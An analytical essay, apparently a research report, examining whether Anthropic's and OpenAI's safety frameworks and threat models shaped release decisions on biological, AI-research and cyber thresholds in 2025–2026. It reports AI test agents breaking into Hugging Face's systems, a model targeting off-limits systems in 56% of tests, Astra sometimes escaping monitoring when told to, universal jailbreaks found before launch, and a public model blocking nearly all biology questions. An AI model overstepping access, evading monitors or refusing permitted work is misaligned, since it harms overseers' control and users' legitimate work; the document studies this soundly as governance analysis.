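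OpenAI also gave novices two one-hour written quizzes about making known biological agents, one with ordinary search and one with ChatGPT Agent. With the model, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and did not find one. But the novices used a version with safeguards, so their scores are evidence of how much dangerous help got through and only weak evidence of the model's underlying ability.

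OpenAI's internal safety group recommended the High rating and then judged the safeguards sufficient. A classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which decided whether the answer was safe to show. On a set of hard cases, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block harmless work. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many questions, and OpenAI patched them all.

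The threat model visibly affected the safeguards both companies built. Experts had told them that making a weapon takes a long series of steps and repeated questions, so Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks rather than blocking single facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI did the same, and because it expected an attacker to keep probing for weeks or months, it also looked for suspicious accounts and banned them. OpenAI's experts also identified a danger that the High threshold did not cover, which was that the model could help trained scientists make known threats. OpenAI says it added protection against this before the launch.

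These are signs that threat models guided decisions, because a company that only needed to justify its launch could have stopped after considering novices. But these signs concern the design of safeguards, where the mixed hypothesis predicts that threat models will have influence.

By August 2026, OpenAI was still treating new models as High in biology, so the precaution had become its normal practice.

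### A test of the novice threat model in a laboratory

Both decisions depended on the assumption that a novice lacks knowledge more than practical skill. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it was unsure about this. The experts it had surveyed generally thought hands-on skill was important, but some suspected it was less of a barrier than people claim. The company had funded longer studies of the question.

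*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported a more direct test, a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory instead of writing plans. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is the best evidence so far against the threat model behind the first biological thresholds, at least for the models of that time. Participants in Anthropic's trial scored two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as without it, but the trial scored written plans, not laboratory work. If written plans improve that much while laboratory results barely change, tests of written plans exaggerate the danger.

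If this result means that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, Anthropic and OpenAI probably introduced safeguards before they needed them. A company that fitted its threat model to its commercial plans would have been more likely to introduce them too late.

The trial doesn't settle the risk from later models, which are more capable and were not tested. Its size also limits what it can show about the models it did test. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of novices would finish the tasks without AI and that the researchers split the 153 people evenly. They would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 28%, but only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. That smaller rise would still mean 50% more successes, which could matter if a great many people had access to the model.

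In addition, the trial studied novices, while Anthropic's later rulings on novel weapons concern well-resourced teams that include trained scientists, who already have the practical skill novices lack. This group resembles the experienced users OpenAI's experts expected to benefit most.

### Sixteen employees and the AI research threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic easily ruled out the AI R&D-4 threshold for Opus 4. The model scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 ruled out the threshold. Four staff members each spent more than two hours trying it on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher. Later that year, Anthropic (2025) wrote a practice report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage its work, although its policy did not yet require one, and asked METR to review it.

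By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rule out AI R&D-4 from benchmark scores alone, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoffs for doing so. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the improvements to its tools that they expected soon. Some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools. In one test, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance.

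Two internal teams wrote and criticised the assessment, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision. Anthropic also volunteered that its staff had worked under time pressure and had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that releasing the model under ASL-3 was right but that the system for deciding had broken down. His reaction to the survey was "Yikes", though he added that every other company's system was worse.

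METR later got a closer look at the survey, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with it:

- The lowest probability that an employee could choose was "<50%" within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% gave the same answer.
- The survey opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs on whether to rule the next safety level out or in. Its central table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
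- Five of the 16 initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but did not do the same for people whose answers implied less risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

A survey conducted this way can produce the result a company hopes for even if no one cheats. Anthropic said that the five employees had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR, which saw only summaries of those conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But if an employee had carelessly underestimated the model, Anthropic would not have asked them to reconsider.

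Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion without the follow-ups. For Opus 4, it had required that fewer than half of the participants think the model could replace a junior researcher, and a result of five out of 16 would have met that condition.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded partly by its own tests, and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of such automation. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it made its decision. METR began its official review in March, when the model was already on sale, so it could not have stopped the release. The agreement between them let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

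Anthropic had little to gain from a favourable ruling, because it already had ASL-3 security and published a sabotage report anyway. The ruling is therefore a better example of a weak procedure than of a company avoiding safety requirements.

Anthropic's later judgments concerned only the threshold for the pace of AI progress. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers, and METR's outside testing supported that judgment. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. Less than four months later, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on a projection. Both statements can be true, because the pace of research can double before any model replaces a researcher. METR had made a similar point in its review, objecting that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic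 acceleration.

### Novel weapons and a less certain answer

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats its leading models, including that one, as having reached CB-1. The difficult rulings are therefore about CB-2.

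Anthropic was already having trouble with the forerunner of CB-2 when it assessed Opus 4.6. In a trial with experts, the model was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made mistakes that would have stopped the work, so Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. But the company admitted that this was less clear than it would like. It had not finished the threat model behind the threshold. It had a limited understanding of who the attackers would be, which abilities they would need and how those abilities would translate into risk, partly because it could not access restricted information.

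Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, although it thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Whether those two statements fit together depends on the wording of the threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Mythos 5 sounds close to that description. But Anthropic had since rewritten its policy, and on 26 May 2026, the month before the ruling, it revised the novel-weapons threshold again to "better track the threat model of concern". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for a later ruling, describes CB-2 as the point where a model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise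 that a novel weapon requires, so a model can help a team a great deal without reaching it.

The new wording may describe the danger better, since a lack of rare expertise could be what holds such programmes back. But the threshold changed shortly before a ruling that would have been harder to make under the old wording, as one would expect if the framework were being used to justify decisions after the fact.

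Anthropic's next decision points the other way. It launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model, with almost all biology queries blocked. It reasoned that skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a narrower filter might miss them. Students, doctors and biologists with harmless questions could not use the model for their work. This is the most visible commercial cost in any of these cases, and Anthropic accepted it after concluding that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

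Blocking biology also let Anthropic sell the model for everything else. On its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic gives the same reason for having two versions, which is to release its strongest models' abilities more widely despite the risk of misuse. The threat model determined who could use the model and for what, but Anthropic still released it.

Anthropic ruled in September, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either. Its *System Card* (2026) again describes a public version with extra biology safeguards. MCNAIR found that the ruling depended heavily on evaluations that people had to run. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Trials with experts are probably better evidence than automated questions, but they are slow, and Anthropic released its next top model ten weeks later.

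In November, Anthropic ruled that this model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the ruling but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

### How the companies resolved their doubts

In 2025, both companies acted as though a model had reached the threshold when they were unsure whether it had. In 2026, Anthropic had similar doubts about the AI R&D-4 and novel weapons thresholds, but each time it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

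One explanation is that it became harder for a company to admit that a model might have reached a threshold and still release it. Anthropic had been preparing ASL-3 safeguards for months when it tested Opus 4, so it could make that admission and still launch. For novel weapons, however, its 2025 policy required safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4. A company in that position has a reason to settle its doubts in favour of release, and nobody outside the company can overrule its decision.

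AI R&D-4 fits this explanation badly, because Anthropic had already met most of the requirements and still ruled out that the threshold had been reached. The evidence also differed somewhat, since Opus 4 had clearly improved on biology, whereas the experts who worked with Opus 4.6 got slightly less help than they had from the previous model. An honest analyst could have reached the same conclusion as the company in each of these cases.

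The 2025 decisions are hard to explain if threat models only justify plans already made, because both companies could have defended doing less. But none of the evidence shows that a threat model stopped or delayed a launch. By the time each company made its decision, it had safeguards it considered good enough to release the model, so these cases cannot show what either company would have done without them.

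## What companies did when models reached the cyber thresholds

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development and release of Astra, later sold as GPT-6 Astra, because tests suggested that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. No company had reported slowing a model for this reason in the biological or AI research cases. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

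### From the first warning to the release

The case began with an accident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume.

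On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

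On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra jobs that OpenAI had not yet moved to more secure systems. It was moving safety research first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

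OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. It gave reporters no release date and released the model two days later.

### What caused the pause

The two-week pause is weaker evidence of the threshold's influence than Fortune's report suggests. Fortune mentioned the pause alongside OpenAI's commitment to stop development at Critical, which suggests that the commitment caused it. But OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its training systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same order of events. OpenAI imposed strict controls after the incident, then added further measures once it saw that Astra might be Critical.

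The accident therefore probably caused the general pause, and reaching the threshold added restrictions. Before 7 August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and for tests in which its most capable models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. It also kept Astra jobs paused until they met its strictest security standard.

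OpenAI did not clearly separate the two causes. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in a post that day it named the accident as one of two developments behind them. It was also under political pressure. An article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted on 10 August described security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and lawmakers pressing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company in that position has reasons to slow down even if it has no thresholds.

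### The rule for a Critical model

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, only a model that scored High or below after safeguards "can be developed further", and the safeguards had to be ready by the time the model reached Critical. OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start Critical tasks unless someone told it to.

The same document has a worked example that closely resembles Astra. In it, staff forecast that a model will become Critical for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards bring the risk down to High. If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms this before development continues past the threshold.

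In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Elsewhere, it required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. It gave detailed examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

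OpenAI did not make that update. When it first warned about Astra, its published rules contained no standard for Critical safeguards. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the weeks since the accident. It published a section headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities" on 1 September, two days before the release. OpenAI therefore specified the safeguards after Astra existed, while preparing to release it. It may have had private drafts, but it described its staff working out the requirements that summer.

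OpenAI had some warning that it would need safeguards. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company was already planning as though each new model might reach the High threshold. It had also promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal ruling.

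OpenAI is following the intended order more closely in biology, where it says no model has reached Critical. According to the system card, it is developing four scenarios in which a more capable model might contribute to a biological catastrophe, has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and has a list of possible safeguards. If OpenAI publishes the standard before a model needs it, outsiders will be able to check that model against a rule that wasn't written for it.

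### Did OpenAI halt development?

Taken literally, "halt further development" means stopping all work on the model, except perhaps safety research, which the 2023 version had expressly allowed. OpenAI stopped only some of this work. Some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and continued, and OpenAI described "smaller-scale work under stricter controls" after the two-week pause.

OpenAI has two defences. The first is that in early August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but had not concluded that it was. The second is that the 2025 framework ends the halt once OpenAI has specified adequate standards, which it could do in a few days by writing them down. The second defence is correct about the wording, but it makes the promise much weaker than most readers would have understood.

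The first defence has a similar problem. If the halt applies only after a formal rating, a company can avoid it by finishing the safeguards before it announces the rating. OpenAI announced the Critical rating together with its finding that the safeguards were sufficient, so it never publicly had a Critical model without approved safeguards. It may have needed those 25 days to test the model, and it did restrict work in the meantime. But it had written that models "forecasted to reach" Critical should be treated with extreme caution, so it could hardly have justified waiting for the rating before acting.

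### A rating OpenAI could have avoided

OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical is better evidence that threat models guide decisions, because the company could have cited test results against that rating. Irregular, an outside firm that tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training.

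OpenAI relied partly on a new benchmark of recent software flaws and partly on trials in which its own experts watched Astra work for many hours without giving it ideas. In those trials, Astra succeeded against a widely used browser and an operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued that two targets are not "many" and that the outside firm's results were more reliable.

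OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, had also become easier to meet. In 2023, a model had to be able to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any model could ever have done. In 2025, sixteen months before using the threshold, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which made the threshold stricter on the company. The other route to Critical, through new kinds of attack, stayed the same.

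But nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the release. OpenAI's leaders made the decision after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members they appoint. The UK AI Security Institute tested how easy Astra was to monitor, but said that it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, while OpenAI said the team still existed.

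### What the safeguards cost

Constantin said the new monitoring uses roughly 20% of compute and called it "a fifth of the machine". But OpenAI's own figure is about 20% of the computing power used for the activity being monitored, which means running models rather than updating them. If that activity took up, hypothetically, 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would add 6% to the total, which is still a lot for a company that competes for chips.

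OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers whenever Astra uses tools, which it said came "with significant compute cost". It also spent an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for about 23 years. The delay probably cost more, but outsiders can't measure it because OpenAI never published the original release date.

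OpenAI also planned to give only a small group of testers Astra's most advanced cyber features at first, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

It is less clear how much this changed for ordinary customers. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which security researchers use to show that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. But the standard version of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had completed only 5%. OpenAI was already withholding this kind of help from the public, so the new rating mainly affected how quickly vetted users got the stronger model. OpenAI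 announced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, according to its *Safety* news page.

OpenAI itself questioned the adequacy of one safeguard, its monitoring of Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try. OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it was less likely to break rules. In tests modelled on the July accident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

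This may have been a reasonable judgement. But six days later OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. If OpenAI had set a Critical standard in advance, it could have specified how often a monitor must catch a model that is trying to evade it. Without such a figure, readers of the system card can see that monitoring had become less reliable but can't tell whether it was still reliable enough.

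### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Six months earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required, and had therefore violated SB 53, the California law that makes developers follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

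They disagreed about one requirement in the 2025 framework. OpenAI promised safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at High in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that this applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. It said its tests and expert judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and conceded that the requirement's wording was ambiguous.

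The framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading. Next to the requirement, it describes the danger that the requirement addresses as a model that gets around OpenAI's internal controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model that cannot act independently for long poses much less of that danger, so there is less need for the safeguards.

But the critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI did not make the requirement conditional on autonomy. It listed "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment were sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to make the argument in a report on those safeguards and have the Safety Advisory Group assess it. Listing the claim there makes little sense if a model without autonomy needs no such safeguards.

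The dispute fits the justification hypothesis fairly well. The first time the requirement came up, following it would have been inconvenient, and OpenAI adopted a reading under which it did not apply. An honest team could have read the requirement the same way, but OpenAI could have published a clarification before the release instead of explaining its interpretation at the same time.

The July accident made the dispute look more important because the danger was of the kind the disputed safeguards were meant to address, and by its chief scientist's account OpenAI had underestimated the model involved. The accident involved a different model during a test, so it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. By September OpenAI was monitoring all of Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company.

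OpenAI covers its legal duties in the *Frontier Governance Framework* and puts practices that go beyond the law in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. Critics may therefore find it harder to argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework also breaks the law, although the two documents overlap.

### Mythos Preview and restraint without a threshold

In April 2026, two months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected technology companies and other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer listed cyber operations, and the company said the policy had not required the decision to withhold the model.

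Anthropic withheld the whole model, not just its most dangerous abilities, and so gave up more immediate public sales than OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic reasoned that attackers with the model could find flaws faster than defenders could repair them, so defenders should have it first. That reasoning is a threat model in the ordinary sense of the term, so threat analysis can guide a decision even when a company's published framework has no rule for that decision.

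Anthropic's decision to restrict a dangerous model without a threshold is evidence against both hypotheses about frameworks. It suggests that OpenAI might have restricted Astra without a threshold too, so the Critical rating may deserve less credit than it seems to. But it also suggests that companies don't analyse threats only to justify a release, since Anthropic had no release to justify and no rule to satisfy.

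A restricted launch can also have commercial advantages. It gives large customers early access, draws attention to the model's capabilities, and saves computing power if the model is expensive to run. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much these advantages influenced its decision.

Anthropic had set no threshold for cyber abilities and made no public promise about them, so it could also choose when to end the restriction and what safeguards would be enough. By June it was selling Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Outsiders could judge whether those safeguards were sensible, but had no earlier commitment to compare them with. OpenAI's critics could at least point to the words "halt further development" and ask whether the company had done so.

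### Two readings of Astra

On the view that the framework guided OpenAI's decisions, the threshold worked. OpenAI had written down the abilities that would worry it, found that a model might have them, and told the public within a day. It stopped jobs that were not secure enough and delayed some Astra work for weeks. It then accepted a rating it could have disputed, limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, and paid for monitoring that slowed its own products. It resumed its large training run for future versions of Astra only after new requirements were in place. None of this would have been necessary if OpenAI had only wanted a document that permitted the launch.

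On the second reading, OpenAI had already planned the release and wrote the standard to fit it. Its first announcement called Astra an "upcoming" model and said OpenAI was testing safeguards suitable for "a deployment of these capabilities". It did not publish any result that would have led it to cancel the release. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and its own employees defined the safeguards and their superiors decided they were sufficient. OpenAI could also benefit from the rating, because a model too powerful for ordinary rules sounds impressive to customers.

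The first reading better explains the pauses and the rating, while the second better explains why the standard appeared so late. Both can be true if the threshold determined the conditions of the release but not whether it would happen. The mixed hypothesis predicts this, and a delay of about four weeks is close to what it allows. OpenAI's decision to hold back training for future models fits the hypothesis less well because it affected more than one launch, but that hold was also short.

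The accident weakens the evidence that analysis guides the company's decisions. In the invented figures used earlier, a company has a 0.3 probability of making a costly safety decision if analysis guides it and 0.05 if analysis only justifies its plans. An observer who started at even odds and saw such a decision would put the probability of guidance at 86%. But after an embarrassing break-in, even a company with no respect for its framework might slow down. If the probabilities were then 0.4 and 0.2, the same observer should put the probability of guidance at only 67%.

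OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical is evidence less affected by this problem. The accident gave OpenAI a reason to improve its security but did not require that rating. A company worried only about its reputation could have made the same improvements and rated the model High, as OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol. A company trying to hide the framework's lack of a Critical standard would have avoided the Critical rating, because it drew attention to that gap.

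### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework, and that it would "evolve" the document. News reports described this as a rewrite. By early December 2026 OpenAI had not published a third version of the framework.

The nearest thing to a new framework is *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November. It describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but OpenAI did not present it as one. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors its models in most uses, including all internal uses with tools, because the July accident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain them.

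A new framework from OpenAI would help show how to interpret the Astra case. If it turns the safeguards OpenAI built for Astra into general requirements, with stated levels of reliability, the company will find it harder to relax them for the next model. If the framework only describes what OpenAI already does, the company may again set a separate standard for the next Critical model. The test is clearest in biology and AI self-improvement, where OpenAI says none of its models has reached Critical, so it can still write the requirements before one does.

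OpenAI has also begun to ask for rules that would bind its rivals. In a proposal summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it suggested a series of thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. It argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, which is also Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, which had become harder with Astra. OpenAI did not specify where that threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

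## What people inside the companies have said

Few people who took part in the companies' decisions have said publicly how threat models were used, so outsiders have to infer it from documents and dates. The fullest account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of safety frameworks. He began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He then led the work on version 3.0 and published a long personal defence of it the day it came out in February 2026.

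### What the policy got done

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on weapons topics better than they would have without a policy very like the RSP. Researchers developed classifiers largely because they were under pressure from the policy to stop jailbreaks, and many other people then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked questions, decide which customers to exempt, and get the outside platforms that offer Claude to apply the same rules.

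Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. From the policy, they all knew that the company had publicly committed to this goal. The policy also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom Karnofsky reported, a reason to be involved in each decision. Without the policy, he thinks, some teams would have made jailbreaks a priority and others wouldn't, and the defences would have been weak because so many parts had to work at the same time.

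Supporting the guidance hypothesis requires a claim like this, because outsiders can see that Anthropic built the classifiers, but only someone who was there can say whether it would have built them anyway. Karnofsky's claim is about safeguards, though, and he gives no example of a model that Anthropic held back because of the policy.

He is less sure that the policy focused the company on the right things. It led Anthropic to work harder on protecting its model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that this took effort away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He is also unsure whether jailbreak resistance was worth all the work.

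His account also helps to explain the revision of May 2025, in which Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats ASL-3 security had to protect against, eight days before activating the standard. He recalls that staff were confused about what it required. Some believed they had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had an easier standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the new limits on data.

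Anthropic's published reason for the revision was that insider theft added little to the threats it was worried about. Karnofsky's recollection makes it more likely that the difficulty of the stricter standard played a part, though he does not say it caused the change. His recollection also suggests that Anthropic did more than the easier standard required.

Karnofsky also saw public justification constrain later decisions. Anthropic wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when someone has proposed changing how the classifiers work or exempting a customer, colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This suggests that defending one decision in public gives a company less freedom in the next. It is better evidence for that than the story of Sogenious Labs, but it comes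 from a single participant who helped write the report.

### Pressure on the rulings

The thresholds above ASL-3 had a different effect. Staff generally understood that ASL-4 would require protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

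Staff could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky says the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 was gone.

He also says the higher thresholds distorted the company's assessment of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of them, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could greatly damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

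This supports the suggestion that Anthropic resolved its doubts about novel weapons in favour of release in early 2026 partly because the consequences of admitting them had become too severe. His account does less to explain the ruling on AI R&D-4, because he names only the higher research threshold as a source of pressure.

His assurance that the calls were reasonable is much weaker evidence than his admission of pressure, because people who rationalise usually believe their own reasons. To illustrate with invented numbers, an insider might give this assurance with a probability of 0.95 if every call had been reasonable, and 0.8 if one had not. A reader who started at even odds should then put the probability that every call was reasonable at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%.

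Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and a year before it struggled to rule out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 was therefore not a hurried response to that model, although Anthropic published it two weeks after the ruling. But he also confirms that people inside the company saw demanding requirements coming and worked to remove them before they applied. He thought that waiting until the requirements were about to apply would have sent a worse signal to other developers, and that this point might come soon.

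Karnofsky and Anthropic also give different main reasons for the change. Anthropic emphasised the collective action problem and the political climate. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the revision was mainly about fixing flaws in the policy's design. He believes both accounts are honest and that they differ because people understood the policy's purpose differently from the start. If so, a company's published reasons for a revision may be sincere and still leave out what mattered most to the person who led the work.

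### From what would be safe to what is achievable

Under the old policy, Anthropic set its safeguards by asking what would make the risk from each threat model low. Karnofsky supported this method in 2023. He assumed that companies would object to anything unachievable, and that it was worth agreeing on what was desirable even if nobody could do it yet. He did not expect people to treat the results as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise.

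Karnofsky now wants goals that are ambitious but achievable, and that will still look worthwhile if circumstances change. When Anthropic's staff wrote the roadmap of safety goals for version 3.0, they asked who would have to be involved in each goal, whether those people thought it was possible, and how the company might come to regret the promise. Karnofsky compares setting achievable goals to running five kilometres, where a runner who tries to beat a personal record will finish faster than one who tries to beat the world record.

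He wants the most risk reduction per unit of what he calls "business pain". He argues that burdensome requirements with little benefit take safety staff away from more useful work, tempt people to satisfy only the letter of a rule, and eventually turn colleagues against safety measures in general.

In a framework's five steps on paper, the threat determines the threshold, and the threshold determines the safeguards. Under Karnofsky's method, the threat model still helps to decide which goals are worth having, but those goals can be only as demanding as the company can meet without falling behind. Anthropic still reasons the older way in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own.

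Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's risk assessments will become more honest because its staff no longer have to show that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards meet a fixed standard. They only have to describe the risk, so an unwelcome finding has milder consequences for the company.

Critics reply that by removing the consequence, Anthropic has also removed the pressure. One complained that the company had given itself far more leeway to decide what the risk is and what to do about it. Another wrote that collecting information voluntarily would not stop a developer from doing what it most wants to do, which is to train and release ever more powerful models. A third feared that if no company has to show that its risks are low before a release, releasing models without such proof will come to seem normal.

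Events since February partly support both sides. Zinner reported that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its AI research threshold, although it could have waited for firmer evidence. This fits Karnofsky's argument that such candour is more likely when an admission has less serious consequences. The critics can answer that Anthropic was candid about a threshold that no longer required it to stop anything. On novel weapons, where it also had doubts, Anthropic continued to rule that its models had not crossed the threshold. Those rulings may have been correct, but they are not evidence that the new policy made Anthropic more willing to admit a crossing.

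Some pressure remains, because a company that reports a high risk may lose customers, alarm investors or attract regulators, whatever its own policy says. The critics are right that the plan now sets the standard, because goals must be achievable, and a goal that would force Anthropic to leave the frontier does not count as achievable. Karnofsky thinks the plan had always set the standard in practice, and that pretending otherwise had made the analysis worse.

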